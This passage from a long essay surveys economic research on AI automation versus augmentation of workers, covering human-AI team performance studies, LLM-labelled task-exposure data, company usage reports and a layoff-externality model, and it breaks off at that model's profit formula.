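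*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a post from the free-market think tank AEI, treats this kind of unpredictability as a reason to doubt that governments can steer AI towards workers at all. It relies on criticism by Joshua Gans, whose own conclusion is narrower. Gans would prefer technologies that raise labour's share of income, other things being equal. But he thinks economists should start by looking for a cost that the market leaves out, as they did with pollution from fossil fuels, rather than by sorting technologies into good and bad.

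### Spreading a skill can lower its price

Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that make skills and expertise "more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". Gans thinks the two parts of this definition conflict. Expertise commands a high price partly because few people have it, so a tool that gives more people the same ability tends to lower its price. He compares this to education. People who could read and write did very well when few others could. Once schools taught everyone, literacy stopped earning a premium, yet nobody says that universal education was bad for workers.

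Spreading a skill could even reduce workers' total earnings. A profession that keeps newcomers out may earn more in total than an open one, just as an industry with one seller can make more profit than the same industry with many.

Acemoglu and colleagues can answer part of this. They call expertise-levelling tools ambiguous, not harmful, and fully approve only of tools that create new tasks. But even new work eventually attracts competition. They admit that today's trainees, once established as spacecraft mechanics, would not welcome a "Liftoff II" that trained their successors faster. The economists say this worries them less, since most people dislike competition in practice. That seems reasonable, but the same answer would apply to taxi drivers facing new competition.

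The classification is also hard to apply to real products. The US Patent and Trademark Office's More Like This search tool finds earlier documents that resemble one an examiner has marked as relevant, even if they use different terms. Almost 80 percent of examiners had tried at least one of the office's AI search features by June 2024, but Acemoglu and colleagues still call More Like This pro-worker only tentatively, and only if examiners use it to make deeper comparisons than they could before. If examiners only do their existing work faster, the tool may just save labour. Gans has the same complaint about their example of an AI teaching aid, which might make good teachers more valuable or might let more people teach well.

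### Automating a rare skill

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that a machine built to replace one person's skill can augment many other people. Since 1865, London's taxi drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets, called the Knowledge, and most study for three or four years. Phones now provide the same ability for free, which has opened the trade to many more people. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. By 2023, more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone, though many presumably worked part-time.

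Their model, which adapts one of Acemoglu's, has two tasks that a firm needs in equal amounts. The first task, such as navigating, requires a rare skill, while anyone can do the second, such as driving. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled worker who spends half the day on each task produces $100 of output. Anyone can earn $40 a day elsewhere, and people without the skill are so slow at the first task that no firm hires them.

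Now a machine takes over the first task, so every worker can spend the whole day on the second. This would double output to $200 per worker, but splitting up the tasks loses 40 percent of that because they no longer fit together as well. The machine costs a quarter of the remaining $120, which leaves $90 per worker.

If only one worker in five has the skill, firms hired only that worker before the machine and can now hire all five for up to $90 a day each. The four newcomers gain as much as $50 each, and the skilled worker loses about $10 if the job used to pay the full $100. If all five had the skill from the start, the machine brings in no newcomers and can only lower pay. Firms might not have to install it, because the threat of doing so would weaken the workers' bargaining position. An engineer who inspected the machine would find no difference between the two cases.

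The $90 is a maximum, since it assumes that workers keep everything left after the machine's rental. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to take the gains. The model also assumes that each unit of output is worth the same however many units firms produce. In the example with one skilled worker, output rises sixfold, and if a city suddenly had six times as many taxi rides, fares would surely fall.

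Agrawal and colleagues also argue the reverse: a machine that augments some workers can displace others. The personal computer, which admirers of Engelbart's tradition regard as the classic machine for augmenting people, made highly educated workers more productive but displaced bookkeepers and clerks, and inequality rose. Agrawal and colleagues therefore advise developers to find the skills that earn unusually high incomes, such as diagnosis, and build machines that let many more people benefit from them. In 2021 the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons and about 3 million for registered nurses, some of whom could do more if a machine made the diagnosis.

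This advice is useful, but it still requires sorting machines, by whose skill they make cheaper rather than by whether they automate or augment. A developer can often tell in advance whose skill that will be, but it is much harder to predict whether the nurses' pay would rise.

### One tool in two markets

Suppose a tool doubles each worker's output, and competition between firms passes the whole saving on to customers, so the price halves. The effect on jobs then depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε. Each worker now produces twice as much, so employment changes by this factor:

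Employment after / employment before = 2^ε / 2 = 2^(ε − 1)

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubled |

The tool is a complement to workers in the market where demand elasticity is 2 and a substitute for them where it is 0.5. In both markets each worker brings in as much revenue as before, because output per worker has doubled and the price has halved. The markets differ only in how much more customers buy at the lower price. A firm can estimate elasticity from its past prices, but a few small discounts are a poor guide to what would happen if the price halved.

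In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automated 90 percent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 percent. Gans tests this idea on lawyers in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If AI reviews the routine documents, the price of legal help may fall enough to attract new clients, and lawyers could spend their days on strategy and judgement. Or there may be less legal work for people, and firms would employ fewer lawyers.

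Employment and pay can also move in opposite directions. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on how automation changes the expertise a job requires. If software takes the routine bookkeeping from an accounting clerk, the remaining work is mostly exceptions and difficult clients. Fewer people can do it, so pay may rise while the number of clerks falls. If a machine takes the hardest part of a job, more people qualify for what is left, so employment may rise while pay falls. A government would therefore have to decide whether to protect jobs or wages before it could call either machine a complement.

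### From the model to the whole economy

Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps that direct people's work. A start-up created Empowerment Companion with a social enterprise in the Pacific Northwest that employs people with disabilities. The app turns a cleaner's work orders into prompts, explains how to remove a stubborn grease stain, and uses computer vision to check the finished job against the contract. Amazon uses the other app, Amazon Flex, to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The economists consider Companion potentially pro-worker but not Flex, though they guess that the technology differs very little. They attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology", and can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

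An employer's intention is a poor basis for a tax, because the employer can change its mind without changing any code. But an inspector could easily check some effects of that intention, such as who sees the camera's results, whether a cleaner may reject an instruction, and whether someone can lose the job over a low score. These depend on the product's settings and the employer's rules, so examining the AI model inside the app wouldn't reveal them.

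Acemoglu and colleagues say that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology". However, MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act* reports Acemoglu's view that tools for electricians or nurses need specialised data and different architectures from general-purpose models. The two statements are compatible if he means the whole system around a model, but anyone hoping to steer what developers train would need to know whether he does. People concerned about safety have better reasons to look at the model itself, since Aguirre's rules and Bengio's Scientist AI depend on what a system can do or has learned to do.

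Autor and Manyika classify each application of AI separately. They think AI can't automate a task and collaborate on it at the same time, and that design and use together determine which it does. Use is harder to regulate than design. Experts often argue with a chatbot to test their ideas, while novices tend to accept the same chatbot's answers as authoritative.

Employers then decide what to do with the time a machine saves. Gans imagines a hospital where AI reads the scans. The hospital could create one broad job, in which a radiologist advises other doctors and oversees the AI, or it could split those duties between a senior clinician and a technical specialist. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) show in *O-Ring Automation* that automating one task can raise the value of the others, because workers can give more attention to whatever still limits the quality of the result. A machine that sorts routine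 scans automates a task, but the radiologist may experience it as help with the difficult scans.

Machines that check people's work could also be of either kind. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out that they can replace human checkers, assist them, or find problems that nobody would have looked for. Suppose auditors used to check 1,000 invoices out of a million. A machine that checks all of them and passes on the most puzzling 1 percent would give the auditors 10,000 to review. This possibility is a deduction, as the paper acknowledges, and better automation could instead reduce human review.

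Some effects reach people who have never used the machine. Automatic translation threatens translators' pay, but Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which it raised eBay sellers' exports by 17.5 percent. Economists can measure such gains only once a machine is in wide use, which is too late to decide whether to fund its development.

### Labelling tasks by the million

Some researchers avoid judging machines and classify tasks instead. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, had a language model label 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 countries, which produced more than 2.3 million classifications. The model first judged whether existing technology, including robots and ordinary software as well as AI, could take over a substantial part of the task at an acceptable cost. If so, it chose one of four labels:

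- substitution only, if the technology can reduce the human labour in the task
- augmentation only, if it mainly makes workers more productive and people stay central
- both, if either is plausible and the outcome depends mostly on workers' abilities or on how managers organise the work
- unclear, if the evidence doesn't settle the matter

In most countries, about 45 to 55 percent of the exposed tasks received the third label. Uncertainty has a separate label, so the technology could go either way on roughly half of the tasks it can reach. What it can do also depends on the country. Software can check land titles where registries are formal and complete, but it is much less useful where the work depends on what people in the local office know.

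In every country, more tasks were labelled substitution than augmentation, but the method makes this result more likely. If a tool helps workers without materially reducing their labour, the task doesn't meet the threshold for exposure and gets no label. The comparison therefore leaves out many of the least threatening AI assistants.

The labels are also less reliable than readers might assume from their number. When Garg and colleagues repeated part of the exercise with a second AI model, the two models agreed on whether a task was exposed in 75 percent of cases. Their ratings were within one level of each other on the study's four-level exposure scale in 95 percent of cases, but one level can be the difference between a tool that only assists and one that takes over part of the work.

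Other researchers have found that models disagree more when they apply an older and more widely used set of rules, which measures how much AI could affect a task but not whether it would replace the worker. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores* compares the scores that three leading models gave to identical tasks. The models agreed as little as 57 percent of the time, and the highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. When the researchers used the scores to estimate AI's effect on local labour markets, one model's scores implied significant harm and another's implied a small benefit that could have been due to chance. In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, published by IZA World of Labor, one of the researchers warns that officials may use such numbers to decide who gets scarce training money.

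Newer models seem to agree more. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn* (2026), the correlations between three models' scores for each task ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. But that paper measures how well AI could learn a task through reinforcement learning, and the models may agree partly because this question is simpler or clearer. Models can also agree because they make the same mistakes. According to Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers*, the scores also depend on how researchers divide jobs into tasks and on whether a chatbot can judge its own abilities. Studies of how people use AI often rely on similar labels.

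Even perfect labels for tasks wouldn't be enough to forecast what happens to jobs. Gans and Goldfarb calculate that when the tasks in a job depend on one another, the usual indices, which average the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace. For example, a radiologist whose routine scans are automated still has the rest of the job to do, and may do it better.

### What an inspector could check before a sale

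Defenders of the distinction don't need a sharp boundary. Autor and Manyika accept that AI is neither pure automation, like a dishwasher, nor pure collaboration, like a stethoscope, but they can still tell functions apart within one product. A car changes gear by itself, while its blind-spot monitor warns the driver, who still does the steering. This difference is clear without predicting the driver's wages.

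The same approach suggests asking whether the person using an AI product can see what a recommendation is based on, overrule it, and get better at the job by using it. CheXpert, the AI tool that failed to make radiologists more accurate on average, did poorly on the first of these three tests. It outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in the study but gave them little idea of when to trust it. They often overruled its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. A hospital could have noticed that the tool lacked explanations before buying it.

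Acemoglu and the computer scientist Zana Buçinca have proposed features that would help with all three questions, according to MIT Sloan. A system could prompt the user for a hypothesis before revealing its answer, or adjust its help to the user's skill, the difficulty of the task and its own confidence. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes benchmarks that measure how much people gain from working with a system, whereas most tests measure what the system achieves alone. Developers could run such tests before release.

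A policy can also work despite some mistakes. Governments tax cigarettes without knowing which smokers will fall ill, because they know what smoking does on average. If products with these features usually raised workers' pay, subsidizing them could be worthwhile even though some would turn out like Amazon Flex. But finding out whether they do would require evidence about pay, which a test of design can't provide.

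Navigation software, for instance, does well on the first two questions, yet it made the Knowledge far less valuable. The questions suit the safety case better, because Karnofsky and Aguirre mainly want people to stay in control, and an inspector can check whether a system waits for approval. But the power to overrule a machine helps only if people use it at the right moments, and CheXpert's radiologists often failed to do so.

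## Do people working with AI keep up with AI working alone?

CheXpert's radiologists had the final say over the machine and often used that authority badly. If that is typical, it is a serious problem for anyone who wants machines that complement people. An employer pays for a person to work alongside a machine because the two do better together than the machine would alone. If the person adds nothing, there will be a market for complementary machines only where the law requires a person or customers want one.

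A person who is worse than a machine at everything can still be worth hiring if machine time is scarce, because the firm may have more valuable uses for its machines. But that person does the tasks the firm can't spare machines for, rather than working with the machines, and is worth hiring only while computing is expensive.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Studies that find AI helps people usually compare people who have it with people who don't. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call this kind of improvement "human augmentation". They reserve "synergy" for a team that beats both the person alone and the machine alone.

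In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people who could see the AI's answers 69 percent. The AI's developer could truthfully advertise a 14-point improvement over people alone, but a travel website that could run the AI alone would lose four points of accuracy by keeping people involved.

Comparing people who work with AI to people who work alone makes sense where law or safety rules out letting AI decide by itself. Elsewhere, an employer will also want to know how well the AI does without the person, which many studies don't measure.

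### What happened to chess teams

Chess is the standard example of people and computers together playing better than either could alone. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, played a match in León, Spain, the following year in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess shortly before. Part of Kasparov's advantage had been his ability to calculate long sequences of moves, which the computers now did for both players.

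In 2005 a chess website held a "freestyle" tournament that any mixture of people and machines could enter. Several grandmasters took part with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary PCs. They were good at deciding which positions the programs should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong machine alone, or a strong player who worked less well with a machine. Writers on business and technology have repeated the story ever since.

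The advantage didn't last, because programs improved at the long-term judgement that people had been supplying. Eventually they made few mistakes that a person could correct. In 2017 a program playing without human help won one of the last large freestyle tournaments. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to consult computers and can spend days on a move, but nearly all top-level games end in draws, so it is hard to tell what the people contribute.

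Chess is an unusually harsh test for people working with AI because its rules never change, the board shows everything that matters, and everyone knows what counts as winning. A lawyer, by contrast, has to find out what the client wants, which may take several conversations and some tact. People will probably remain useful partners for longer in law than they did in chess, though we can't infer from chess how much longer.

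### A hundred experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine tests with different scoring systems, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average team did better than about 74 percent of people working alone.

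| Comparison | Hedges' g (positive favours the team) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

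People did much better with AI than without it, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a document or making an image, teams did slightly better than either would have alone. Only 34 of the effect sizes were for creation, and the gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to share, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine.

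Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. With hotel reviews, the AI was better than people, and adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are worse than the AI overall are also worse at knowing when to overrule it. People still gained the most from AI's help when the AI was better than they were, even though they tended to make its results worse.

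Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a machine is right in a share *a* of cases. A person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct answers:

Team accuracy = a + (1 − a)c − af

A person reviewing a machine's answers helps only if (1 − a)c is greater than af, where a is the share of answers the machine gets right, c is the share of its mistakes the person corrects, and f is the share of its correct answers the person wrongly overturns. If the machine is right 80 percent of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its mistakes can wrongly overturn up to 12.5 percent of its correct answers before doing more harm than good. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the limit is about 0.5 percent. A reviewer whose skill never changes can therefore go from helping to doing harm as the machine improves, and something like this seems to have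 happened in chess.

CheXpert gave radiologists little indication of when to trust it. Better explanations might not have helped, since on average neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed the teams' performance. Dividing the work in advance may be more promising. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave each partner separate parts of the task, and they showed a small gain that could have been due to chance.

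Most of these systems are now very old by AI standards. The analysis also leaves out tasks that one partner couldn't do alone, so it would exclude a case like the Chinese couriers who used a chatbot to phone customers they couldn't hear.

### Trials with newer systems

Later trials mostly tested general-purpose chatbots, often in medicine. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 92 doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. They managed five written cases that called for judgement about treatment and further tests. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 by itself scored 0.9 points higher than the doctors using it, a difference well within the margin of error. Like most of the older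 experiments, the trial found augmentation without synergy.

Members of the public did much worse. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out important details, and the chatbots mixed good suggestions with bad ones. A more knowledgeable chatbot wouldn't necessarily fix this, though one that asked better questions might.

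A Swedish breast-screening trial called MASAI, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026, tested dividing the work between radiologists and software. Normally, two radiologists in Sweden read every scan. In the AI group, software sorted the scans of more than 50,000 women by risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read the riskiest. This cut the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. Cancers that came to light between screenings, many of which an earlier reading might have caught, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. So radiologists working with the software did at least as well as two radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the software read scans alone, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologists were necessary.

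### The doctor missing from Microsoft's study

Microsoft's research on MAI-DxO, its diagnostic system, appeared in *Science* in October 2026. The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, explains that a doctor or an AI system chooses what to ask and which tests to order, and a separate AI model reveals only the information requested. MAI-DxO decides what to ask by simulating a panel of clinical experts, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

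MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83 percent of these cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors got 36 percent right with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

Microsoft compared its system, MAI-DxO, with individual doctors but did not report results for a doctor working with it. The closest it came was a doctor with a textbook, and even that raised the score by 14 points. Improving on MAI-DxO would have been harder, because it was wrong in only 17 percent of the difficult cases. A doctor who corrected a quarter of its mistakes would still lower the overall score by overturning more than about 5 percent of its correct answers. Generalists who score 36 percent on such cases might well do that. Specialists might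 not, but Microsoft didn't test them with the system either.

Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. The study will use real patients instead of simulated ones, but it still won't test doctors working with the AI. A separate emergency-room study in *Science* didn't test that either. In early cases, an AI model was right or very close about 67 percent of the time and doctors 50 to 55 percent, according to Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. David Reich, a hospital executive who wasn't involved, told TechSpot that the open question was how to introduce such a system in ways that "actually improve care".

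### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results:

| Task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
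| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to October) |

These figures are for agents alone, and OpenAI didn't run a controlled comparison with researchers working alone or alongside agents. But people decide what needs doing and give the agents limited pieces of it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

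OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement could come from researchers learning what agents are good at. A researcher who picks suitable tasks raises the agents' "unaided" success rate.

Interviews at OpenAI suggest that people still contribute ideas too, but may not for much longer. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. OpenAI's own position was that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

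OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. The agents evidently complement the researchers who answered, yet those researchers would give up many of their colleagues for access. But such answers may be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

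Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude helped produce the ratings, which is a reason for caution. METR separately found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If METR is right, researchers with good agents get more done than researchers with poor ones. No leading company has tried doing its research without people, so nobody knows how much people still add.

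Running agents is also still expensive. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000. A person who can stop agents from wasting a day on a bad idea can therefore save a lot of money.

### Scoring AI by what people achieve with it

Developers tend to improve what they measure, and most tests measure AI working alone. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that this steers developers towards building AI that replaces people. On a standard test, a system earns no credit for asking a useful question, admitting uncertainty or teaching its user something. They cite a finding that making an AI more accurate can make a team of people and AI less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

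They propose a trial in which programmers fix real bugs in public software. It would have four groups: people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI taking turns. This would allow both comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish. The researchers would record how many bugs each group fixed, how long it took, and whether people accepted the AI's good suggestions and rejected its bad ones.

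Cost is an obstacle to testing with people, because developers have to recruit and pay them, whereas an automatic test can run overnight. Kulveit and colleagues would use automatic tests for basic screening, AI models that imitate human users for quick experiments, and trials with real people for systems close to release. They admit that the simulated users probably underrepresent tiredness, emotion and human bias. Since these are some of the main reasons real teams fail, experiments with simulated users might miss important problems.

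A more serious objection is that such scores could reward developers for making people dependent on AI. Suppose a worker scores 60 alone and 80 with an AI system, and a year later scores 50 alone and still 80 with it. The measured benefit of the AI has risen from 20 points to 30, but only because the worker has lost skill. A developer could therefore raise its score by making people less able to work without its product. It could also build a system that did all the work itself and count a person watching it as a team member.

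People who work with AI risk becoming dependent on it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without AI. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without AI, then 17 percent worse than them in an exam where no one had AI. Another group used a chatbot that gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. They did 127 percent better in practice than the students without AI and about as well in the exam.

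Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, because their trial would also test people without AI before and after the session. But a programmer won't lose much skill in an afternoon. To detect the decline in the example above, researchers would have to follow people for months, and few developers will delay a release that long. Most of us have forgotten how to do long division without much harm, but losing a skill matters more when a person has to take over from a failing machine, as the pilots of Air France Flight 447 did.

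### Which human advantages could last

People will probably lose their advantage in accuracy first, because developers can measure accuracy and train for it. Knowledge of the situation may remain an advantage for longer. A doctor may know that a patient always plays down pain, and a manager may know that two colleagues can't work together. But a company can record its meetings and messages and give the records to a machine, which would then have much of the same information as the manager.

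People keep some advantages even when machines are better at the work. If a surgeon is negligent, a court can award damages and a medical board can withdraw the surgeon's licence. A machine can't be punished, although its owner can. A country might reasonably insist that someone it can punish be responsible for every operation, however skilled the machines become. People also have the authority to decide what they want. An AI system may predict the effects of chemotherapy better than any patient, but only the patient can decide whether another six months of life is worth the sickness.

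Customers may also prefer a person. Chess programs have been far stronger than grandmasters for years, yet fans still follow human champions and sponsors still pay them. The fans want to see people play without computers, and organisers expel players who secretly use them. A preference for human work can therefore keep people employed without creating demand for machines that assist them.

None of these advantages guarantees many jobs. One doctor could take legal responsibility for thousands of machine diagnoses a week, with no time to check them. Patients, customers and owners have the authority to set goals, but most employees already work towards goals someone else has chosen. A law requiring a doctor to make the final decision might not last either, because hospitals would have a strong case for changing it if they could show that patients did better when nobody overruled the machine.

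## Do markets produce too much automation?

Hospitals, law firms and software companies decide how much work to automate mainly by comparing costs. Their decisions also affect people who have no say in them, such as the graduates they don't hire, the shops where those graduates would have spent their pay, and the customers who get a lower price. Economists call automation excessive if the total losses to everyone affected exceed the total gains, so a job loss alone doesn't make it excessive.

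### What people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index classifies how people use its model Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, or only asks for changes to the result. It counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something, or uses it to learn.

Automation and augmentation are about equally common in chats with Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that about half of chats were automation. The figure was 77 percent for businesses using its application programming interface (API), through which a company's own software can send Claude work without anyone typing. Anthropic's January report (Anthropic 2026) put chat at 45 percent automation and 52 percent augmentation. The March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic 2026), found that by February 2026 augmentation had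 risen slightly again in chat and automation had fallen sharply in the API, though API users were still far more likely to simply give orders. The fall in API automation may partly reflect the growth of Claude Code, a coding agent that splits each job into many small requests, which Anthropic counts separately.

Anthropic's June report (2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. People gave Claude 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work. About two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when they did the same kinds of work. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single instruction in Claude Code. The gap remained when the products ran the same model, so the products an AI developer builds seem to affect how much people delegate, even if the underlying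 AI doesn't change.

How researchers label conversations can reverse the result. Jadhav and Danve (2026), in *The AI Skills Shift*, used Anthropic's data to conclude that 78.7 percent of AI use was augmentation. But they counted "feedback loops", in which users only ask for corrections, as augmentation, while Anthropic counts them as automation. Feedback loops made up 32.5 percent of the total, so augmentation falls to 46.2 percent under Anthropic's definition.

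Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, compared what workers want with what start-ups build. They asked 1,500 American workers about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and asked AI experts which of those tasks AI could do. Workers wanted automation for 46 percent of the tasks. In 45 percent of occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. The researchers then matched the tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, a large start-up investor, and found that 41 percent of the matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate.

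This mismatch may be less serious than it sounds. Workers were unenthusiastic about more than half of all tasks, so start-ups that picked tasks at random might have done no better. Workers' wishes also don't reflect the benefits to customers, such as exporters who use automatic translation.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Job losses from AI have been rare so far, with some prominent exceptions. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. But executives have reason to prefer that explanation to admitting that they hired too many people.

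The clearest signs of change concern young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that since late 2022 French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others, but it found no discernible fall in the total number employed.

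Other studies find little or no effect on jobs. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. It also found that youth hiring fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, perhaps a weak economy, explains part of the decline. A study described by the newsletter Decided found no statistically significant rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI. It did find that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14 percent less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, but that result was barely statistically significant.

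Interviews suggest why a change in hiring might not show up as unemployment. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated the position. Most of the companies that cut back on hiring expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. One cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90 percent. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose companies for variety, so the proportions may not hold for the whole economy.

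Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. People's attention had come to limit what the agents could achieve, which makes some employees more valuable but gives the company little reason to hire beginners.

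Employment figures alone can't show whether there is too much automation. Suppose an employer stops hiring junior analysts. If the people it would have hired soon find equally good work and customers pay less, the country has probably gained, but if they spend two years unemployed, their loss may exceed the employer's saving. The employer's hiring figures would be the same in both cases. Stable employment wouldn't prove that markets had got the balance right either, because other kinds of AI might have created better jobs. To show that automation is excessive, economists need to identify a cost or benefit that employers ignore.

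### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) propose that layoffs at one company reduce other companies' sales, because workers are also customers. The company that lays people off keeps all the savings on wages but bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

The paper's model has multiple identical firms, each with the same number of jobs. The values below are the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $100 a day.

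| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of firms in the industry | 1, 2 or 10 |
| L | Jobs at each firm before automation | Any number |
| w | Daily wage for one job | $100 |
| c | Daily cost of AI that does the job | $30 |
| s = w − c | Saving from automating a job, before integration costs | $70 |
| αᵢ | Share of its jobs that firm i automates | The firm chooses |
| ᾱ | Average share automated across all firms | Depends on every firm |
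| k | How steeply integration costs rise | $100 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost pay that laid-off workers recover through new jobs or benefits | 0.3 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales the industry loses for each automated job | $35 |
| Π₀ | A firm's profit if nobody automates | A constant |

Firm i's profit, πᵢ, is:

πᵢ = Π₀ + L(sαᵢ − ℓᾱ − ½kαᵢ²)

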